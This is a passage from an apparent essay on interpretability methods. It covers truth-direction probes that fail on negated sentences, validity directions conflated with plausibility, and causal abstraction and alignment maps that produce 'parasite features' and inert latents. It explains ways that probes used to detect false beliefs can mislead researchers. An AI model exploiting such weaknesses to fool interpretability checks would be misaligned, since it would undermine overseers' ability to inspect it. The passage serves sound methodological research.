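On the first reading, the network is wrong about brains, and more accurate training data might correct it. On the second, the direction's activation is correct, and anyone using the direction to detect false beliefs is measuring popularity. To get some evidence, we can tell the model in the prompt that the claim about brains is a popular myth and see whether the activation falls when the model reads the claim again. If it stays high, the description theory no longer supports "true". If it falls, the description theory supports "true", but under the function theory we would still need to know what the direction was useful for in training.

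## Checking that true statements stay true

A researcher who defines a concept using a feature will want to reason with that definition, whatever the feature refers to. Suppose she defines "mentions coffee" as "activates latent 512" and replaces the first phrase with the second throughout her notes. The replacement is safe if it doesn't change whether any sentence in the notes is true or false.

A translation T turns each sentence S about concepts into a sentence T(S) about features. T is truth-preserving over a set of sentences and a set of situations if, for every such sentence in every such situation,

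S is true if and only if T(S) is true.

Both halves of "if and only if" are needed, because a translation that turned every sentence into "0 = 0" would keep true sentences true but also make false ones true.

The claim that T preserves truth means little unless we specify which sentences and situations it covers. The situation includes the prompt. Poulis and colleagues trained some probes on bare statements about cities and others on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" The two kinds of probe gave almost perpendicular directions for simple statements, their negations and their conjunctions. A definition that fits bare statements may therefore fail when a question precedes them.

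### Four grades of translation

Some kinds of sentence demand more of a definition than others.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What the definition must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statement about an actual case | "This text mentions coffee" | The concept's extension among actual texts |
| Logical compound | "This text mentions coffee and doesn't mention tea" | Nothing further |
| Counterfactual | "If the author had cut the second line, this text wouldn't mention coffee" | The extension in situations that never occurred |
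| Report of belief | "The editor believes that this text mentions coffee" | More than the extension in every possible situation |

If T preserves the truth values of simple statements, it also preserves those of their logical compounds, because it leaves the logical words unchanged. T(not S) is "not T(S)", and T(S and R) is "T(S) and T(R)". If S and T(S) have the same truth value, so do their negations, and we can repeat this step for any compound of simple statements. The same holds for "every" and "some". Quine called a language with only such devices extensional. In an extensional language, terms that are true of the same things can replace each other in any sentence without changing its truth value.

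The counterfactual "If this animal had lost its kidneys, it would still have had a heart" may well be true, but it becomes absurd if we replace "a heart" with "kidneys". Testing such counterfactuals on a network requires interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* notes that the word "necessarily" causes similar trouble. It is necessary that every creature with a heart has a heart, but not that every creature with a heart has a kidney.

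### Swapping terms in belief reports

Quine examined a test for sameness of meaning in which we swap two expressions and see whether any true sentence becomes false. Suppose a child has learned that frogs have hearts but has never heard of kidneys. "The child believes that frogs are creatures with a heart" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "creatures with a heart" with "creatures with a kidney", even if the two terms apply to exactly the same animals.

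The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* traces the difficulty to Gottlob Frege's work of 1892 and credits Quine with bringing it into modern discussion. The difficulty also affects names. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but denies that Clark Kent can, though they are the same man. If we could swap the names and keep these statements true, she would believe something and also its negation, which would make her irrational, but she seems merely uninformed.

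Quine also argued that free swapping would make belief reports useless. Let n(p) be 1 if p is true and 0 if p is false. Someone who believes that Paris is in France, and who can follow this definition, also believes that n(Paris is in France) = 1. For any other true sentence q, n(q) is the same number as n(Paris is in France). If we could swap one for the other inside a belief report, this person would also believe that n(q) = 1, and therefore believe q. Anyone with one true belief would then believe every truth, and by the same reasoning anyone with one false belief would believe every falsehood. The philosopher Charles Sayward, who defends the argument against its critics, suggests that Quine wanted to show that "believes" has no sense that permits such swaps.

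Even an excellent definition of coffee fails at this grade. An editor can believe that a text mentions coffee without believing that it activates latent 512, which she has probably never heard of. I don't think this counts against a definition meant for sorting texts, since "water is H₂O" fails in the same way. It does matter when the belief is the network's, because showing that a model believes an animal has a heart doesn't show that it believes the animal has a kidney, even if hearts and kidneys always go together.

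### Two places for the word "not"

The guarantee for logical compounds applies to compounds in the researcher's notes, not to compound sentences that the network reads. Let r(x) be the reading of a truth direction on a text x. The definition counts x as true if r(x) is above a cut-off t.

| Sentence in the notes | Translation |
|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" is true | r(Paris is in France) > t |
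| "Paris is in France" is not true | r(Paris is in France) ≤ t |
| "Paris is not in France" is true | r(Paris is not in France) > t |

The translations in the top two rows use the same reading, so if one is right, the other must be too. For the bottom row, the researcher has to run the network on a new text and read a new activation. No rule of logic relates that activation to the earlier one, so a correct reading on "p" doesn't guarantee a correct reading on "not p".

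The bottom two sentences in the table amount to the same claim about Paris, which is why people treat them as interchangeable. A researcher could avoid the problem by deleting "not", running the network on the plain sentence and reversing the result. She would get correct answers, but she would be handling the negation herself, so they would not be evidence that the network can handle it.

### Probes that do worse than chance

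Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes that classify statements accurately can fail when those statements are negated. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell using LLaMA 30b, training small four-layer networks as probes on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. Probes trained on every topic except scientific facts classified 81–83% of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

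They then added the scientific facts themselves to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations of statements about companies. This raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%. (Their version of contrast-consistent search did no better, and mostly detected which sentences contained a negation, although they had normalised the activations to hide this.)

A probe that simply couldn't handle negation would score about 50%, so a score of 37% needs another explanation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) offers one based on two directions in activation space. True sentences score higher than false ones along a general truth direction, whether or not they contain "not". Along a polarity-sensitive direction, true sentences score higher than false ones if affirmative and lower if negated. Both directions separate true from false affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those learns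 a mixture of the two.

For the four sentences about Paris, let b again be +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't, and let t now be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The polarity-sensitive direction gives the same values as b. Suppose the probe's reading is αt + βb, with positive weights α and β. On affirmative sentences b equals t, so the reading is (α + β)t, which always has the right sign. On negated sentences b equals −t, so the reading is (α − β)t, which has the right sign only if α is greater than β.

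| Sentence | t | b | Reading if α = 3, β = 1 | Reading if α = 1, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | −2 | 2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

Both probes classify every affirmative sentence correctly. The probe with more weight on truth also classifies the two negated sentences correctly, but the one with more weight on belonging gets them both wrong.

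Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each direction explains, and found that the balance changes across layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. *Truth is Universal* had analysed layer 12, so its two-dimensional picture may describe one stage of processing more than a structure that holds across layers.

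Results also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found to the models rather than the probes. It trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success only meant ranking true statements above false ones more often than chance, which is far less than a truth-preserving translation requires. But the trend suggests that a truth direction found in one model may not exist in another.

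### Readings with the wrong sign

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied negation in six language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. His measure was d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which psychologists use for how well a judge tells two groups apart. Pick one true and one false sentence at random, and let AUC be the probability that the true one scores higher. Then

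d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1. A negative d′ means that false sentences tend to score higher than true ones. A perfect ranking would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock capped AUC just below 1, which gave a maximum of 4.54 for his 748 pairs of sentences.

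The pairs came from Marks and Tegmark's city datasets. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied them to negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the base versions of the models (the versions before assistant training), d′ was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. A true negated sentence therefore scored higher than a false one only about 18% of the time in OLMo 2 and 16% in Apertus.

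Laubrock concludes that the direction encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of negation. Such a direction would score the false sentence "Paris is not in France" above the true sentence "Paris is not in Spain". This probably explains most of the result. But if the direction had encoded only whether the two belong together, and as cleanly as it does in affirmative sentences, d′ should have been close to −4.54. The probes may also have picked up some information about truth, as in the mixture above, or whether the two belong together may be harder to read when a sentence contains "not".

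After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, probes trained the same way had the right sign on negated sentences, with a d′ of +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus. So the same method for finding a truth direction fails in one version of a model and works fairly well in a later one.

Fine-tuning also improved the models' own answers when Laubrock asked whether the negated statements were true or false. The d′ of these answers rose from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already ranked the negated statements perfectly.

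### Perhaps another feature carries truth

Someone who believes that these networks represent truth can reply that the researcher picked the wrong direction, and there is some support for this. Probes that Laubrock trained on the negated statements themselves reached the maximum of 4.54 on held-out pairs in all six base models. The truth of the negated statements was therefore fully decodable, even where the direction from simple statements got them backwards.

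I don't think this result shows that the models had combined the fact with the negation, although Laubrock reads it that way. When every sentence in a set contains "not", the true ones are exactly those whose city and country don't belong together. A probe can reach the maximum by detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the answer, even if the network never combines that information with the negation. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a forecaster who gets share prices right by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice without being his opinions.

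Better evidence would be a single direction with a single cut-off that sorts all four kinds of sentence into true and false. No weighted sum of polarity and belonging can do this, so a linear probe that succeeds must rely on a combination of the two that the network has already computed. *Truth is Universal* reports that affirmative and negated statements both separate well along its general direction, which is the right kind of result.

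The researcher should also fix the direction before testing it on new kinds of sentence. Otherwise she can respond to each failure by finding another probe, until she has separate ones for plain statements, negations, lists and so on. Together these probes might pick out the right statements, but she would have supplied the rule for choosing between them, and the network might have nothing that corresponds to that rule.

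The evidence from other compounds is mixed. *Truth is Universal* found that two dimensions were still enough for sentences with "and" or "or", and for sentences in German. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on counting claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" transferred poorly to lists of five cities, with an AUC of 0.57. Probes trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information. The model may judge a two-city claim by checking each city, without counting. If so, the shorter task doesn't require the feature that the longer one needs.

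A direction that handles negation could still track a property close to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list candidates such as "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". They argue that labelled data will never exclude them all, because people can only label sentences whose truth they agree on, and those tend to be checkable and widely accepted. Some of these candidates are easier to exclude than others. Neither an obscure fact that the model knows nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a direction for that property should be low on both, while a truth direction should be high on the fact. This test would not exclude a direction for what textbooks assert if a textbook mentions the fact, because that direction would also be high on it.

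In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) followed what is now good practice by fitting a truth direction to statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, along with their negations. They then applied it unchanged to copies of the model fine-tuned on invented documents about the people who use AI. Some copies were trained on documents in which most users want to help others, for example, and some on documents in which most want to exploit them. In each copy, the account of users from its own documents scored higher than the competing accounts, and the effect held when the claims were negated. This check rules out a direction that ignores "not", but it can't distinguish a direction for truth from one for what the training documents assert.

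Finally, a feature that represents truth for the network should affect its answers. Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model, at layer 12 and only at the words of the statement. This transferred 82% of the improvement that fine-tuning had produced on negated statements. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how OLMo 2 represents the negated statement itself, and the base model's later layers could already use the changed representation. In Apertus, the same procedure transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement came from positions after the statement. These results show where the improvement is located, but they don't isolate a direction for truth.

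### Valid arguments and true conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The conclusion of a valid argument can still be false if a premise is false, and some invalid arguments have true conclusions, such as "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines." A definition of validity in terms of features therefore has to distinguish validity from the truth of the conclusion.

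Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested this with 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. When they asked Qwen2.5-32B whether each argument was valid, without letting it reason step by step, its accuracy was as follows:

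| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias by averaging the two gaps in accuracy, which are 39 points for valid arguments and 31 for invalid ones. This gives a bias of about 0.35, on a scale where 1 would mean that the model judges validity entirely by the conclusion. Letting the model reason first reduced the bias to about 0.10.

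They then computed a direction for validity and another for plausibility, each as a difference between average activations. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine between these directions was 0.53–0.64, an angle of roughly 50 to 58 degrees. The validity direction was much less aligned with the directions for two control concepts, with cosines of 0.10–0.13 for whether one term is more general than another and −0.12 to −0.17 for whether a request is harmless. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations could change a model's answer about validity. Models whose validity and plausibility directions were more closely aligned tended to have a stronger bias.

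These directions depend on the bias, because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the activations by the models' own verdicts instead of the correct answers. If a model tends to call arguments with true conclusions valid, the average for "valid" will include too many of those arguments. The overlap might also partly reflect a general tendency towards favourable verdicts, since "valid" and "true" are both approving words. The controls make this less likely but don't quite rule it out, because neither involves judging whether a claim or an argument is correct.

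Grouping arguments by the model's verdicts is a reasonable way to learn what the model classifies as valid, but the resulting definition can match those verdicts without matching logical validity. If we replace "this argument is valid" with "this argument scores high on the validity direction", we should expect some false sentences to become true, mostly where a bad argument has a true conclusion. If we instead replace "the model classifies this argument as valid", the sentences about those arguments may keep their truth value. A researcher who reports that a direction stands for validity should say which of the two replacements she means.

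### Assigning truth conditions and explaining them

If a translation passes every test so far, we know under what conditions each sentence about features is true, but we don't yet know why those are the right conditions.

*From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) develops a formal semantics for the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and for similar systems. In this semantics, a vector refers to an object, each position in the vector corresponds to a property, and the number at that position is the property's value for that object. The network's weights specify how an operation preserves, replaces or combines properties. An interpretation is coordinated when what happens to the numbers matches what happens to the properties.

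In an example of my own, we interpret the two numbers in the vector (3, 2) as the coffees and teas in an order. An operation adds them to give 5, which we interpret as the number of drinks. The arithmetic matches this interpretation because coffees and teas together make up the drinks. But it would match just as well if we interpreted the two numbers as a household's cats and dogs and the sum as its pets.

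Giunti and Garavaglia say their semantics doesn't settle such a choice. It deals with the assignment of meanings to a system's parts, and leaves room for different theories of when those parts really stand for anything and what makes them stand for one thing rather than another. We would need one of those theories to justify "drinks" over "pets".

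## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the concept

Most of the checks so far leave the network running as usual. The claim that a network uses a direction to represent truth also needs evidence from interventions, which change an activation partway through a run. Interventions can test counterfactuals such as "if the activation along this direction had been low, the model would have answered FALSE".

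### Steering, removal and interchange

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. The three usual interventions replace h with a new activation h′:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction: h′ = h + αv.
- Removal deletes the component along the direction: h′ = h − (v · h)v.
- Interchange runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and gives the base the source's value along v: h′ = h_b + [v · (h_s − h_b)]v.

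For example, suppose v = (1, 0) and the base activation is (3, 1). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 1), and removal gives (0, 1). If the source activation is (−2, 7), interchange gives (−2, 1).

Steering shows whether later layers respond to v, but not whether any ordinary input moves the activation in this way. A large α can also produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use, which may be why Llama just repeated "Coffe" when Ronge and colleagues steered it most strongly.

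Removing the direction v tests whether the network depends on the information along it, but either result can mislead. If performance falls, v may have carried other information as well, so experimenters compare the fall with the effect of removing random directions. If performance does not fall, the network may have a second copy of the information, or later layers may compensate.

In an interchange intervention, the new value is one the network itself produced, and the researcher can often predict a specific output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two-digit addition. The base is "The sum of 27 and 64 is", which the model completes with 91. Someone doing this sum on paper would carry a one, since 7 and 4 add up to more than 9. The source is the sum of 18 and 11, which has no carry. If the model stores the carry along v, giving the base the source's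 value should change the answer to 81. An intervention that merely copied the source's answer would produce 29 and fail this test.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this idea into a definition. Suppose an algorithm computes an intermediate value f(x) from its input x, then uses both to compute its output, g(x, f(x)). In the addition example, f(x) is the carry. Swapping the carry inside the algorithm gives g(x_b, f(x_s)), the base's sum with the source's carry. Let N(x_b, x_s) be the network's output after the matching swap of activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

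N(x_b, x_s) = g(x_b, f(x_s))

for every pair of inputs. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the condition also requires the undisturbed network to give the algorithm's answers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state a more general condition:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the low-level system, such as a network, and H is the high-level algorithm. L_i is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Run" gives the resulting values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. We should get the same values whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

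Geiger and colleagues point out that when a network and an algorithm meet this condition, hypothetical statements as well as factual ones stay true when translated from the algorithm to the network. For example, "If the carry had been 0, the answer would have been 81" is true of the algorithm, and its translation, "if the value along v had been the one from 18 + 11, the output would have been 81", is true of the network. Causal abstraction guarantees this only for counterfactuals that the interventions cover, and interchange interventions cover only values that some actual input produces.

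Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This score needs a baseline, because if the swap should leave the answer unchanged for half of the pairs, an intervention with no effect scores 50%.

The researcher also has to find the right part of the activation to swap. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Experimenters couldn't find groups of neurons that held these two results, but they did find the results after rotating the space of activations.

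The method, distributed alignment search, leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. For each pair of inputs, it applies φ to the hidden states h_b and h_s, swaps some of the resulting numbers, reverses φ and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts φ to bring the output closer to the algorithm's. This trains φ to produce the same agreement that researchers later cite as evidence. If φ is flexible enough, it may produce this agreement whatever the network does.

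### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen. If φ may be any reversible function, then any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network, in the version restricted to interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always lead to different activations, at every layer.
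3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why. Under the second assumption, an activation identifies the sum that produced it, so a complicated enough φ can assign the right carry to each activation even if the network never computes a carry. Under the third assumption, some activation leads to the output 81, and we can choose φ so that the swap produces that activation, in which case the algorithm is in φ rather than in the network.

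The proof shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could learn it from data, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In the task with two pairs of objects, non-linear maps matched the two-step algorithm almost perfectly at every layer. Linear maps matched it much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which on its own might suggest that the network no longer stored the two comparisons there in a usable form. Non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights, on a task with two possible answers.

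In a typical prompt from the second task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply Juana's name. The proposed algorithm records whether the two names recur in their original order or in reverse, and uses this to choose the name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so in practice the problem extends to models that the theorem doesn't cover.

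Two other results suggest safeguards. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task during training. The non-linear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. A map that depends on having seen particular names is poor evidence about how the model handles names in general.

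We could respond by allowing only linear maps. This would be reasonable if networks encode concepts linearly, but they may encode some concepts in other ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity in φ to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

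Philosophers had a similar argument long before distributed alignment search. In 1988, Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A stone in the sun passes through slightly different physical states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ as it warms up. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", then the stone also goes through A, B, A, B. (Newman's objection to Russell exploits the same freedom to define things as we like.)

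Chalmers replied that one matching sequence isn't enough. It must be a system that would also have made the right transitions in circumstances that never arose. For automata whose states have several components, he required a separate part of the system for each component, with the right causal relations between the parts. The stone fails because it has no parts that would have behaved as the rules require if the automaton had started in another state.

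Causal abstraction already requires a network to match an algorithm in other circumstances, since their outputs must agree after interventions. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem about alignment maps as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. The same network can satisfy the counterfactuals required by different algorithms under different alignment maps.

Chalmers's demand for separate parts would block the theorem if only neurons and groups of neurons counted as parts, because φ mixes the neurons. But trained networks spread information over many neurons, and the same restriction would exclude the rotation that revealed the two comparisons in the network for pairs of objects, which looks like a real discovery. The main question is which redescriptions of a network's parts to allow, and adding more counterfactuals doesn't settle that.

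### Dormant directions

Allowing only rotations doesn't rule out every false match. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions." According to the summary in *Parasite Features*, an illusion involves two directions at right angles. One separates the inputs by the concept but has no effect on the output. The other can change the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary with the inputs. A swap along the diagonal between them picks up the difference between the inputs from the first direction and adds part of it to the second. The output then changes as if the network used the concept.

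Makelov and colleagues considered these interventions unfaithful because they exploit a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that genuine features can also lie partly along such directions. Suppose a concept raises and lowers two numbers in an activation together, and the next layer reads only the second. The concept's direction is then the diagonal between the two, although later layers ignore one of them. A swap along this diagonal is legitimate, because the number with an effect really does vary with the concept. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.)

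The reply seems right, and it suggests a better test than looking for ignored directions. The researcher can split the diagonal into the part that later layers read and the part they ignore, then swap only the part they read. This changes the output in the genuine case but not in the illusion, because there the dormant direction has the same value for both inputs.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows that the same thing can happen when neither direction is dormant or ignored. A parasite feature is a false match in which an alignment map links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. The motivating example is a model that supposedly chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is a man or a woman.

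Suppose the model has a gender direction and a grammatical number direction at right angles. The gender value is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The number value is −0.5 for both, because both are singular. The model writes "is" when the number value is negative and "are" when it is positive.

| | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
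| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after a swap along the diagonal | 0 | +0.5 | are |

The diagonal, at 45 degrees to both directions, is v = (1, 1)/√2. The base's value along v is (−1 − 0.5)/√2 = −1.5/√2, and the source's is (1 − 0.5)/√2 = 0.5/√2. The difference is 2/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1). Adding this to the base moves the activation from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. When the woman is the base and the man is the source, the same procedure gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Someone who looked only at these two swaps would conclude that feminine subjects cause plural verbs.

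We can detect the mistake with other swaps. Swapping number alone does nothing, because both inputs have −0.5. Swapping gender alone gives (1, −0.5), which still leads to "is". Swapping both gives the same point, which is where the source started. A genuine feature for the verb would still have its effect if we swapped the whole plane that contains it, but here the effect appears only when we swap one particular mixture of gender and number.

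A rotation can create such effects only to a limited extent. In this example, the swap raises number by 1, half the difference in gender. If number had started at −1.5, it would have reached only −0.5, and the verb would have stayed singular. With a linear map that also stretches the space, the swap can take a difference along one direction and add any multiple of it along another. One such map uses only the difference in gender, 2, and adds it to both directions, which moves (−1, −1.5) to (1, 0.5).

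Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create a false match under fairly general conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, and another must control the output. The two directions can be unrelated, but the inputs in each group must lie close enough together along the first direction that swaps within a group don't change the output by accident. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

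They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions. For Pythia-1B, they trained it on 400 sentence pairs, and on held-out pairs the subject's gender could strongly influence the verb's number. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds for the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best pure rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation did about as well as the more flexible map, with a factor of about 13. It is unclear why the models differ, but pure rotations evidently aren't always safe.

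The gender example wouldn't deceive a careful researcher, because these models don't normally write "the woman are" and so fail the definition of causal abstraction when the base and source inputs are the same. The second experiment is more worrying because it tests for the carry in addition, which a published interpretability benchmark had proposed as a plausible variable. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, so its ordinary behaviour doesn't count against the proposal. Rotations could not locate a carry in the model, but the slightly more flexible map did, most successfully at layer 20.

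Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that this carry is a parasite feature. The first comes from moving test prompts to points all over the two-dimensional plane and recording how the answers changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other diagonal. The original prompts all lay in a region where the answer didn't change, so swapping the whole plane should have had no effect, as in the example with gender. By contrast, when they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, each prompt lay in the region that produced its own verb form.

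Second, removing the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. If the last digits are random, 45 of every 100 sums need a carry, so losing the carry should have lowered accuracy far more. Later layers may have compensated for some of the loss, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on the plane for the carry.

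Third, they retrained the map so that swapping the carry would change the answer by n instead of 10, for each n from 1 to 9. Every version was at least 96.6% accurate. All nine of these hypotheses are false, so the method's success for 10 tells us little about whether that hypothesis is true. This is the most convincing of the three arguments, and other researchers could easily copy the test. The result doesn't show that Llama lacks a carry, which could still exist in a non-linear form.

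A claim about truth could fail in the same way. Suppose one direction records whether a city and a country belong together, and another controls whether the model answers TRUE or FALSE. An alignment map could join the two and pass an interchange test on affirmative sentences, even if the model never uses the first direction to set the second.

### Matches that are never active

A sparse autoencoder's latent can match a feature's direction without responding to the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often this happens in a toy network with known features. The network compressed 32 features into 8 numbers and represented 22 of them well. Bal counted a latent as matching a feature if the absolute cosine between their directions was at least 0.90. Bal called a match "causally inert" if the latent was never active when the feature was present.

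By this definition, 17 of 22 matched features (77%) were inert in a degraded autoencoder, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in a well-trained one. Some of the inert features had matched with a cosine of almost exactly 1, so a stricter geometric test would not have excluded them.

One reason that removing a matching latent can have no effect is that the network can store two features in opposite directions, u and −u. A latent with direction u matches both if we ignore the sign. But a latent's activity can't be negative, so this one is active only for the first feature, and removing it changes nothing when the second is present. Subtracting the latent's direction from the activation can still push the output towards the second feature. Bal found five opposite pairs in which steering through the latent worked well although removing it had no effect. An "inert" latent is therefore one that doesn't respond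 to the feature, but it may still be useful for steering.

The other cause occurs in autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each input. In the degraded autoencoder, the matching latent often scored too low to be kept. Both causes differ from the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found, which requires one feature to be a special case of another.

Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of the seven (14%) was inert. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%, so we can't yet say how common the problem is in language models. A few latents were also the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which is another reason not to name a latent after the direction closest to it.

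### A defence of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues accept that nearly any network matches any algorithm if we allow every reversible map, but still defend causal abstraction. They hold that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system under some redescription of its parts, and they are inclined to think this is also sufficient. They adopt an account of causation on which explaining an output means finding out what would have changed it and how we could control it. The theorem guarantees that if a network solves a task, there are interventions on it that work like changes to an algorithm's variables and can change one variable without changing the others. This could be seen as useful to anyone who wants to control the network.

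They give an example of their own that challenges this view. A circuit compares two pairs of objects using two internal units. The first unit checks whether the first pair matches, but no unit separately checks the second pair. The second unit computes the final answer in one step from all four objects, and the output copies it.

We can still define the missing check, "the second pair matches", as the two units having the same value. This is always correct because the final answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. Under this definition, the algorithm that checks each pair separately is a causal abstraction of the circuit. But intervening on one of its variables can require rewriting how the circuit computes. For example, to fix the first check at "match", we have to make the second unit depend only on the second pair.

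Geiger and colleagues say that such a circuit even satisfies Harding's conditions of information, use and misrepresentation, but acknowledge that many people would deny that it runs the two-check algorithm. They say this is because we usually want more than control over one fixed task. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If she does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, we can expect her to manage pairs of arrows too, once she can tell up from down. We have no similar reason to expect the one-step circuit to handle a new kind of pair.

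The algorithm's variables can support predictions like this only if they correspond to states that are native to how the system works. Geiger and colleagues think this requirement may justify the focus on linear maps. They cite experiments by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers may be given the same question with prices in Turkish lira.

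This is a good defence of causal abstraction as part of an explanation. It includes the concession that matters most for claims about concepts, that a match on one set of inputs doesn't determine which concept the network uses. The results on parasite features show that a linear map isn't a sufficient safeguard, so a researcher has to test the predictions about new inputs rather than infer them from the type of map.

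### Control and possession

A feature is faithful if it accurately reflects how the network reaches its output. *Parasite Features* argues that a faithful feature must match an algorithm under intervention, but that a feature can match without being faithful. A feature has an input side, which determines its value for each input, and an output side, which determines what that value does. Researchers can join the input side of one feature to the output side of another. The combined feature tracks the concept and lets them control the output, although the network itself never connects the two sides.

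A successful swap through an alignment map may show only what happens once the map is attached, not whether the network used the concept beforehand. Similarly, if someone tied a weathervane to a car's steering wheel, the wind would control where the car went, and we could predict its path from the weather. This wouldn't show that the car responded to the wind before the weathervane was attached.

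Steering provides even less evidence that a model has a concept, because it doesn't test which inputs activate a latent. In Bal's opposite pairs, an extreme case, a latent can steer the model towards a feature to which the latent never responds.

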